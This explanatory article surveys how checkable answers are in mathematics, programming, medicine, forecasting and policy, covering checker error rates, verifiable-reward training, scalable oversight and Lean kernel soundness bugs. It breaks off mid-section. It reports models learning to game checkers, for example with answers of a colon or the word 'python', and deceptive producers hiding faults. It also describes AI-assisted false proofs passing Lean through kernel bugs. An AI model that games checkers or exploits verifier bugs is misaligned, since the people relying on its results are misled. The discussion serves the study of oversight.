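# How checkable are answers in different domains? From formal proof to open-ended judgment

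## What does it mean to check an answer?

An answer is checkable to the extent that someone who did not produce it can find out whether it is right. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof step by step, a medical claim may need a trial that runs for years, and on many questions of ethics and public policy people do not agree on what would count as a check. These differences between domains matter for how far anyone should trust an expert, a published study or a piece of software. They also matter for supervising artificial intelligence, since AI systems now produce more proofs, programs, forecasts and advice than people can read.

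### Five claims

Mathematicians check a proof by reading it and asking whether each step follows from the steps before it. The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a function called the zeta function equals zero, and much of what mathematicians want to know about the prime numbers depends on it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a more general version, which he had obtained with AI models from Anthropic. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant in which people write statements and proofs so that a machine can check each step. A person would need about 600 days to read the code at one line a second, eight hours a day.

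A programmer claims that a program sorts any list of numbers into ascending order. Someone can test the program on a few lists and inspect each output in one pass, but the claim covers every list, and ten different numbers alone can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Checking the claim for all possible inputs requires a proof that the program sorts every list correctly.

A company claims that its drug cuts the risk of stroke by a fifth in adults with high blood pressure. To check this, researchers recruit thousands of patients, randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo, and later count the strokes in each group. Chance can create a difference between the groups or hide one, so the trial gives an estimate with a margin of error.

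Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning next year's election. Nobody can check the forecast until the votes are counted, and even then one result is little evidence of whether 70% was right, since a candidate with that chance of winning still loses three times in ten. To check the probability, people have to compare many forecasts by the same person or method with the outcomes.

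Finally, an adviser tells a city that it should charge drivers to enter the centre. The advice includes predictions, such as that traffic will fall and buses will run faster, which the city could check by measurement after it introduces the charge. It also includes a judgment, which traffic measurements can't settle, that these gains justify the burden on people who have no good alternative to driving.

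### Checkers and their errors

A *checker* is any procedure, mechanical or human, that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Examples include the proof assistant Lean, a journal referee, and a clinical trial. The *ground truth* is the fact that makes an answer right or wrong, whether or not anyone can discover it. For example, a drug either prevents strokes or does not, even if nobody runs a trial to find out.

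Most checkers work from a *specification*, a statement of what an output must satisfy. A specification is *partial* if wrong outputs can also satisfy it. Suppose the tests for the sorting program check only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer can fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. *Gaming* a checker means producing outputs that pass the check without having the quality it was meant to detect. Partial specifications make this easier.

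A checker can accept a wrong answer, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a right one, which is a *false rejection*. For example, a program that compares an answer with an answer key character by character will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports measurements of both errors on one set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A *model judge*, an AI model that grades the output of a person or another model, rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

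How far a user can trust an accepted answer depends on these rates and on how often the producer gets the task right. Suppose the model judge grades 1,000 answers, half of them right. At the measured rates, it passes 419 right answers and 168 wrong ones, so about 29% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 are right, it passes 84 right answers and 302 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 78%.

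A *sound* checker never accepts an answer that is wrong by its specification. A procedure that rejects everything is sound, so a useful checker must also accept right answers when the producer supplies good evidence for them. Computer scientists call this property completeness. In the theory of interactive proofs, where a checker questions the producer before deciding, researchers relax soundness to allow a small probability of error. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, ran one such procedure with an allowed error probability of about one in a trillion.

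Lean checks a proof only relative to its specification. The computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean is a bigger worry than a bug in the software. After such a mistake, Lean may verify a proof of a different theorem from the one people had in mind.

### Cheap, costly and disputed checks

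People often sort tasks into those that are easy to verify and those that are hard. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the hard tasks have little in common except that they aren't easy to verify. A basic distinction among them is between tasks that have a right answer that takes a lot of work to establish and tasks where people dispute whether a right answer exists.

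When a question has an answer that is easy to check, anyone can repeat the check, and disagreement tends not to last. This is true of a sorted list, and of a proof in Lean if the statement has been translated correctly. The claims about the drug and the election also have answers, and people broadly agree on how to get them, but doing so is expensive or slow. More money would pay for a larger drug trial, but checking the election claim means waiting for the election. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose, though finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

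The congestion charge is hard to check for a different reason. Two people might agree on every number, from the minutes bus passengers would save to what a night cleaner would pay, and still disagree about whether the city should act. More data would improve the predictions behind the advice but wouldn't settle that disagreement. Some philosophers think one of the two people is mistaken, while others think there is nothing for them to be mistaken about.

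A claim can also become easier to check depending on what comes with it. If someone merely announces that the Riemann hypothesis is true, a checker has nothing to work with. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose would take specialists months to read, while a proof in Lean could be checked by a machine. Wei similarly observes that reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written a good set of tests, checking each further attempt takes seconds. The effort goes into writing the tests, which every later check reuses.

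### Why checking can cost less than finding

In a Sudoku, the solver fills a grid of 81 cells so that each row, each column and each of nine smaller boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. To check a filled grid, a person reads 27 groups of nine cells, 243 readings in all, and confirms that the printed clues are unchanged. A puzzle with 50 empty cells has 9<sup>50</sup> possible fillings, about 5 followed by 47 zeros. Solvers avoid nearly all of these because each clue rules many out, and a computer finishes an ordinary puzzle in a fraction of a second. The difference in work between solving and checking widens as the puzzle grows. A 100 by 100 grid still takes only 30,000 readings to check, but the work required by known solving methods grows enormously in the worst cases.

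Factoring shows the same gap. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, and trying the primes in order, succeeds at the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 times 97, takes one multiplication. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difference with much larger numbers. Its public key contains the product of two secret primes, and an attacker who recovers the primes can read the messages. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. Multiplying its two factors by the method children learn at school takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop performs almost instantly.

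Computer scientists capture this pattern in a class of problems called NP. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computational Complexity's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a program can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

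The definition guarantees evidence only when the answer is "yes". If no such group exists, there may be no short way to show that. Many questions that matter in practice have this form, including whether a program is free of faults. It is easier to show that a program has a fault, which takes only one example, than to show that it has none.

The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without any hint. Whether P and NP are the same is an open problem, so no one has proved that the gap between finding and checking is unavoidable. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every method for certain NP problems must be. It published the argument with a Lean version. Even if the argument holds up, it would not establish that P equals NP, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental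 rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. But the announcement is a reminder that people believe in the gap largely because many have tried and failed to find fast methods.

Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) argues that errors by an AI model are tolerable where verifying a solution is far easier than generating it. The user can discard the failures and ask again. With the essay, the user could spend more time checking than the model had saved.

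### Training on verifiable rewards

Developers also use checkers to train AI models. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions steer the training. A *verifiable reward* replaces those predictions with the result of an automatic check. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model generates several attempts at a question, a checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and the training procedure makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely and attempts like the rejected ones less likely. One common procedure scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread (the standard deviation). If two of eight attempts pass, each of those two scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every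 score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Training also reinforces bad answers that the checker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a model trained against such a judge can learn to give that response.

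### Relying on work beyond one's own ability

People constantly rely on work they could not do themselves. A passenger crossing a bridge cannot repeat the engineer's calculations, but has more evidence than the engineer's assurance, because inspectors have examined the bridge and lorries crossed it yesterday. Without such evidence, people have only the word of whoever did the work. A clear and confident explanation adds little because it comes from the same source.

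In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Some came with Lean certificates, which gave outsiders a reason to believe them without relying on OpenAI's reputation. For the rest, outsiders had to wait for specialists to work through the text.

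A case from cryptography shows how easily a producer can sometimes provide such a reason. In November 2026 false claims that RSA had been broken spread on social media. Anyone with a practical method for breaking RSA could demonstrate it without revealing how it works, by publishing the factors of a challenge number that no one has factored. The results Anthropic then released concerned different encryption methods and were harder for outsiders to judge. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that Lean had confirmed the proofs against their formal statements, but that, by Anthropic's account, only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. Readers therefore still had to trust AI models to have checked that the statements matched the papers.

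Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and concludes which laws the company broke. An expert could read the same pages, but at great expense. They propose instead that the model commit to every small judgment its conclusion depends on, prove that the conclusion follows from those judgments, and then undergo spot checks.

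The method works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgments changed. A false conclusion then requires many false judgments, and a random sample will probably include one. If more than 1% of the judgments must be false, 300 random checks miss them all less than 5% of the time. The checker also returns the model to a saved state between questions, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. In a trial where a simple image classifier supplied the judgments, the checker consulted it about 76 times. Computing the largest result directly would have taken about 67 million consultations. Spot checks provide no guarantee when the conclusion is not robust, as in a legal case that depends on a single email.

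## How can domains be graded by how checkable they are?

Several researchers have proposed scales for grading tasks, or the checks available for them. These scales all place formal proof near the top and open-ended advice near the bottom, but they measure different things.

### Three published schemes

In July 2025 Wei listed five properties that make a task easy to check and therefore, in his view, easy to train AI on. For such a task, everyone agrees what a good solution is (objective truth). Checking a solution takes a few seconds (fast), and a computer can check many at once (scalable). The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality (low noise), and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward). Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 is a task with all five properties. A program can quickly test whether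 an arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer. Most AI benchmarks lack the fifth property, but averaging the results of many pass-or-fail questions still gives a graded score.

In *Verifiability*, published that November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again from the beginning (resettable), make a great many attempts (efficient) and get an automatic score for each one (rewardable). Wei's list has no equivalent of the first condition. That condition matters for tasks such as negotiation, because two companies can't hold the same negotiation a thousand times, even if everyone agrees afterwards on who did well. Karpathy doesn't require objective truth. His examples of verifiable tasks include getting people to spend time watching videos, since a computer can count the minutes exactly even if people disagree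 about whether the videos were worth watching.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank types of checks into eight tiers in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They ask whether passing a check means the claim is true, and whether an AI system could pass it without being right.

| Tier | Kind of check | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that run the output, or scores for its separate steps | Programming |
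| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Tracing claims to cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | A score that stands in for the real goal | Automated research loops |
| VI | Judgment of a human expert | People working with AI |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | An AI model's own opinion | Model judges |

Human experts rank only sixth because a persuasive system can mislead them. The order in the middle is debatable, though. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a review can cite real sources and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. An expert reader might notice this error when a citation check would not.

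They also warn against giving a whole system one grade. Suppose a program finds an equation that fits some measurements. New measurements can test the equation's predictions, so those predictions belong in Tier II. There is no such test for the claim that the equation is the true physical law, because many other equations may fit the same data. Readers can easily come to trust this untested claim because the predictions have been tested.

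### How mathematics earns different grades

Domains, like systems, are not uniform. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) pair each of five domains with one type of check, such as symbolic comparison for mathematics, execution for code and judgments of meaning for healthcare. But they add that the software for these checks is often fragile and expensive, even in structured fields.

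In mathematics, how checkable an answer is depends on the method used to check it. When developers train AI models on mathematics problems, they often use a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key and ignores the reasoning, rather than using Lean or a human reader. *rethinking verifiability*, a researcher's blog post, distinguishes these problems from programming tasks that come with their own tests. Somebody must already have solved a problem to provide an answer key, so this method can't check an answer to an open question.

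Automatic checking of mathematical answers is also unreliable on questions with known answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing the mathematics, so any rejection was a mistake. Of four widely used checkers, the most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software disagreed about half the time. In one of them, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the errors, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could get it rejected.

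A different checker in the same study made the opposite mistake with large numbers, accepting wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, though it rejected 1,001 when the right answer was 1,000.

False rejections are the more common problem for this kind of checker. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were right. In another comparison, rule-based checkers recognised on average 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), this is partly because they miss equivalent answers in different units. Many of these faults are easy to fix, but until someone fixes them, a reported score in mathematics depends partly on which checker produced it.

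### Seven dimensions

A single ladder combines at least seven features of a check:

- *Cost* is the work and money that each check takes.
- *Delay* is how long people must wait for a verdict, however much they spend.
- *Noise* is how often the checker errs on ordinary answers.
- *Coverage* is how much of the claim the check examines.
- *Fidelity* is whether the specification says what people meant.
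- *Agreement on the standard* is whether people accept the same account of what makes an answer right.
- *Resistance to gaming* is how hard the check is to game.

An election forecast can be checked against an official result that almost everyone accepts, but that result may be a year away. Tests of a program finish in seconds, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Neither ranks simply above the other, because "more checkable" can mean more than one thing. Which kind of check is preferable depends on whether the user can wait and how much harm an untested case could do.

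Coverage can be complete while fidelity is poor. Suppose a library's specification requires a program to sort authors by the numeric codes that computers assign to letters. A proof could show that the program does this for every possible list. The program would still put Éluard after Zola, because the code for É is higher than the code for Z, and readers looking under E would not find him.

Putting more resources into a check doesn't always make it more accurate. *Sherlock* (2025), which compares ways of checking the steps of AI workflows, finds that redundant checks sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing conflicting judgments. In robotics, however, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off across about 150 checkers, in which verdicts that take few resources and come early and often tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task. Having a person watch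 the robot takes many resources but judges the task itself, while the robot's own measure of confidence takes almost none and mainly describes the robot. Lean avoids this trade-off for formal proofs because a computer can apply its rules with few resources and without observing the physical world.

Noise and resistance to gaming are also easy to confuse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's training questions, so that right answers to those questions earned nothing and wrong ones earned a point. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct, although another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A model trained with that checker got 0.6% of its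 answers right, compared with 85.6% under a correct one. The model could learn to write "python", but it couldn't have controlled which questions had reversed rewards. A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform once a producer starts looking for its weaknesses.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using an AI agent to find such weaknesses in advance. The developers gave the agent a list of known tricks, told it to try them on their training tasks, and discarded every task on which it succeeded in cheating. The report treats resistance to manipulation as a separate requirement from testing every part of a task and matching its description.

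Agreement on the standard has a mathematical treatment in Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He defines a ceiling R as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the question itself resolves. What remains has two parts:

1 − R = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>

The first part, δ<sub>r</sub>, comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as another medical test for a patient. The second, δ<sub>u</sub>, comes from matters of taste or judgment with no fixed value. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both are zero (his example is formal proofs), ideally verifiable if only δ<sub>u</sub> is zero (medical diagnosis), and unverifiable if δ<sub>u</sub> is above zero (open-ended advice).

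This scheme separates a shortage of facts from a dispute over standards, but it leaves out the effort and delay involved in checking. R measures information but not the work of extracting it, so a mathematical question can score a perfect 1 even if nobody knows the answer. Forecasts are also hard to place, because the missing information does not exist yet. Putting advice in the last class assumes that moral questions have no fixed answer, which some philosophers deny.

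### When right answers are rare

Even noise is hard to reduce to a single number. One common summary, which Gupta and Joshi use, is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0.

A checker that accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones has a score of 0.99. If half of 10,000 candidates are right, it accepts 5,000 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 1% of what it accepts is wrong. If only one of the 10,000 is right, it accepts that one and about 100 wrong ones, so about 99% of what it accepts is wrong.

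In general, if p is the share of candidates that are right and f is the rate of false acceptance, the wrong share of the accepted answers is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

as long as the checker accepts every right answer. When p is far smaller than f, nearly everything that passes is wrong. For half of the accepted answers to be right when p is one in 10,000, f must also be about one in 10,000.

By comparison, a checker that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 60% of the right ones scores only 0.4, yet every answer it accepts is right. Someone using it would need 25,000 attempts on average to get a right answer accepted, instead of 10,000 with a checker that accepts every right answer. In a search for something rare, extra attempts are usually a smaller problem than a hundred false discoveries.

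A false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 is hard to reach and to demonstrate. One checker for scientific software, described in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), still accepted 2% of wrong outputs after extensive calibration. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need to try about 30,000 wrong answers and see none accepted.

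More computing power doesn't solve the problem. Someone can keep generating answers until one passes, but at p = 1/10,000 and f = 1% the accepted answer is still right only about 1% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this limit in practice on two sets of programming exercises with incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so repeated attempts could not raise them to the level of a sufficiently strong model. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

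*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that a majority vote among a model's attempts will miss the right solution when the model finds it only rarely.

A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checkers that each accept one in 100 wrong answers would both accept only one in 10,000. But checkers often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

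The false acceptance rate can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In another cited study, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger models. An error rate measured on mistakes that are easy to catch may therefore be far too low for the difficult problems where people most want help.

### Is checking easier than finding?

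Many arguments for delegating work to AI assume that people can check an answer more easily than they can produce it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes a strong version of this view to fellow researcher Paul Christiano and says it would make delegation workable very generally.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth rejects the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He argues that people draw this intuition from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check, so the reasoning is circular. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether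 it halts.

Several commenters objected that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one barely over the limit, they can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can refuse any program that isn't obviously suitable. Another reply was that "checking" in complexity theory means checking a proof, and Wentworth's example doesn't include one. If the programmer must also prove that the program halts, the checker only has to follow the proof.

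One commenter suggested numbers with exactly two prime factors as a better example than halting. Such a number is easy to produce, but it can be hard to recognise unless the producer also provides the primes.

The strongest objection to the optimistic view is that the producer of an answer may be trying to deceive the checker. A deceptive producer will look for inputs where the checker fails, so the checker has to work on every input. By this argument, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Asking for another attempt helps little if the deceptive answer looks fine.

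The optimists answered that a checker can have help. A security hole may be very hard to find, but once somebody points it out, others can usually confirm it, by carrying out the attack if necessary. One AI system could therefore search for faults in another's work. A sceptic replied that the user wants to know whether any faults remain, and repairing the reported ones doesn't show that.

The halting example is much weaker if the checker can refuse unclear answers. But the checker will then also reject good work whose producer can't supply a clear proof, and a claim such as "this software has no security holes" may have no short proof. The disagreement is therefore most serious when a producer claims that something is absent and has a reason to hide it.

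Changes in how hard answers are to produce also matter. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that AI programming systems now generate complex programs so easily that checking them reliably has become harder than writing them, the reverse of the usual relation. This can happen without any program becoming harder to check, because writing one has become easier.

The commenters did not settle whether an AI system could create faults that people fail to recognise even after someone points them out. One optimist cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and said that laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they see an explanation. The opposing argument was that people would mostly miss the worst examples, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. The optimist proposed looking for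 intermediate cases, in which a fault takes one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

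## Why can a small program check a proof that no one has read?

A person reading a mathematical proof has to fill in steps the writer left out, and may get one wrong. By the time the proof assistant Lean checks a proof, every step is explicit. Each step has to follow one of a fixed set of rules, so a program can check it without understanding the theorem. The part of a proof assistant that does this is called the *kernel*, and only the kernel can accept a proof. Lean's kernel has thousands of lines of code, but it can check proofs with millions.

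### From a statement to a verdict

Here is a complete Lean file:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
#print axioms two_plus_two
```

The keyword `theorem` comes first, followed by a name, a colon and the statement, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains for a similar line. The proof comes after `:= by`. Here it is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

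`rfl` is an instruction that Lean follows to build a *proof object*, a formula that records every step of the proof. The object for this theorem records only one step, that a number equals itself. The kernel then checks whether the object proves the statement. It calculates that 2 + 2 is 4, so both sides are the same number, and it accepts the proof. If the author had typed 5 instead of 4, the two sides would differ and Lean would reject the proof.

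Longer proofs combine smaller ones. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Wherever a proof object uses this function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A. Compilers make a similar check when they reject code that passes a name to a function that takes a date. The check doesn't depend on why the author took a step, so the kernel handles every step the same way, however long the proof is.

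The second line of the file tells Lean to list the axioms, which are the assumptions the proof uses without proving. This theorem needs none. Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three: that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and that one can merge equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, into one. If an author leaves a gap in a proof, Lean's placeholder for the missing part also appears in the list.

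The axiom list can expose a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short bogus proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. It exploits a bug outside the kernel, and its axiom list has a fourth entry, which shows that it also relies on Lean's compiler, the software that turns Lean code into a running program. But a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a weaker theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a file with one theorem, for which one release of Lean listed two axioms and the next listed three because it had picked a different library proof of a minor fact.

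### Why the producer doesn't need to be trustworthy

A lot of software helps turn the author's instructions into a proof object for the kernel to check, and any of it may contain mistakes. An AI model that writes the instructions may make more mistakes, or may cheat. If the kernel is sound, it rejects any faulty proof object, however it was produced, so a model can submit a million bad proofs and one good one, and only the good one passes. For this reason, Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, call the design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

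But the proof's author must not be able to interfere with the kernel. A Lean file is also a program, and building it runs the author's code, which could alter the kernel's memory. Lean's reference manual therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. The user first writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof object as plain data. According to the manual, the remaining checks run outside the sandbox, where the author's code can't reach them. They confirm that the theorem matches the trusted statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

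A proof assistant can check a proof without storing it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Robin Milner designed a proof assistant called LCF, in which "theorem" is a protected type of data. Only a few functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a theorem. Any theorem in the program must therefore have come from those rules, so the program can discard the steps, which saves a lot of memory. But without a stored proof, someone who wants to recheck the theorem later has to run the original program again and can't just give the proof to a checker that somebody else wrote.

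### The Riemann hypothesis

On 12 November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, published advice on how to interpret claims that Lean has checked a proof. He sets out four questions in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
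4. Is the Lean proof valid?

Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis eight days later, as 175,187 files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code had no comments and came with only a four-page note. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, which he chose not to publish because it ran past 250,000 pages.

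The first question was unusually easy to answer because the proof uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

Compiling the code took more computing resources. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with help from Anthropic's Claude Code. Dozens of other people also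 compiled the files and got an identical exported proof.

For the third question, volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement and depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

Sutherland's log shows how far the fourth question had got by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | Origin | Status (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, one file at a time | Official | Accepted all files by about 18:17 |
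| nanoda, on the exported proof | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted at 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Written in Lean, with a formal proof of its soundness | Accepted at 21:19 |
| lean4lean, one file at a time | Written in Lean, closely follows the official kernel | Accepted all files by about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Official | Still running |

Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it couldn't handle one of the definitions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports a separate series of checks that finished without errors on 21 November.

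That day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" that it was correct. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof. According to Maier, that run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, although the official kernel had accepted every file separately. The discrepancy makes little difference to the verdict, because several other kernels had accepted the whole export by then.

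Nobody could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Rubinstein used AI models to write a guide for human readers, which reached 265 pages by 22 November. It was still incomplete because it reduced the hypothesis to 13 other statements and proved none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours.

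### Bugs in the kernel

The argument for ignoring the producer depends on the kernel being sound. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to the notes Lean (2026) published with the fix on 22 July, only code running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug, so Comparator's users were safe.

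A more serious bug came to light three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

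The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a check that the kernel skipped in an unusual kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. De Moura, who created Lean, writes that the developers posted a repair an hour after Gopinathan's report. Lean (2026) acknowledged in that day's release notes that Comparator gave no protection this time, because the faulty proof survived export.

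Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that has since been fixed. The file put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. A false proof rarely gets past two checkers with unrelated bugs by chance, but a person or AI model that knows about both bugs can build one that does.

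Lean's developers then searched for more bugs with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. They found further errors in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. The release notes of 10 August (Lean, 2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected exported proofs.

Some people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs instead of finding real proofs. Breitner, who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He still thinks the only real remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness.

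### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner began his first attempt on 30 July, working with Claude. It was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Every run would have produced its own justification, so nobody would have needed to trust the checker as a whole. The extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it.

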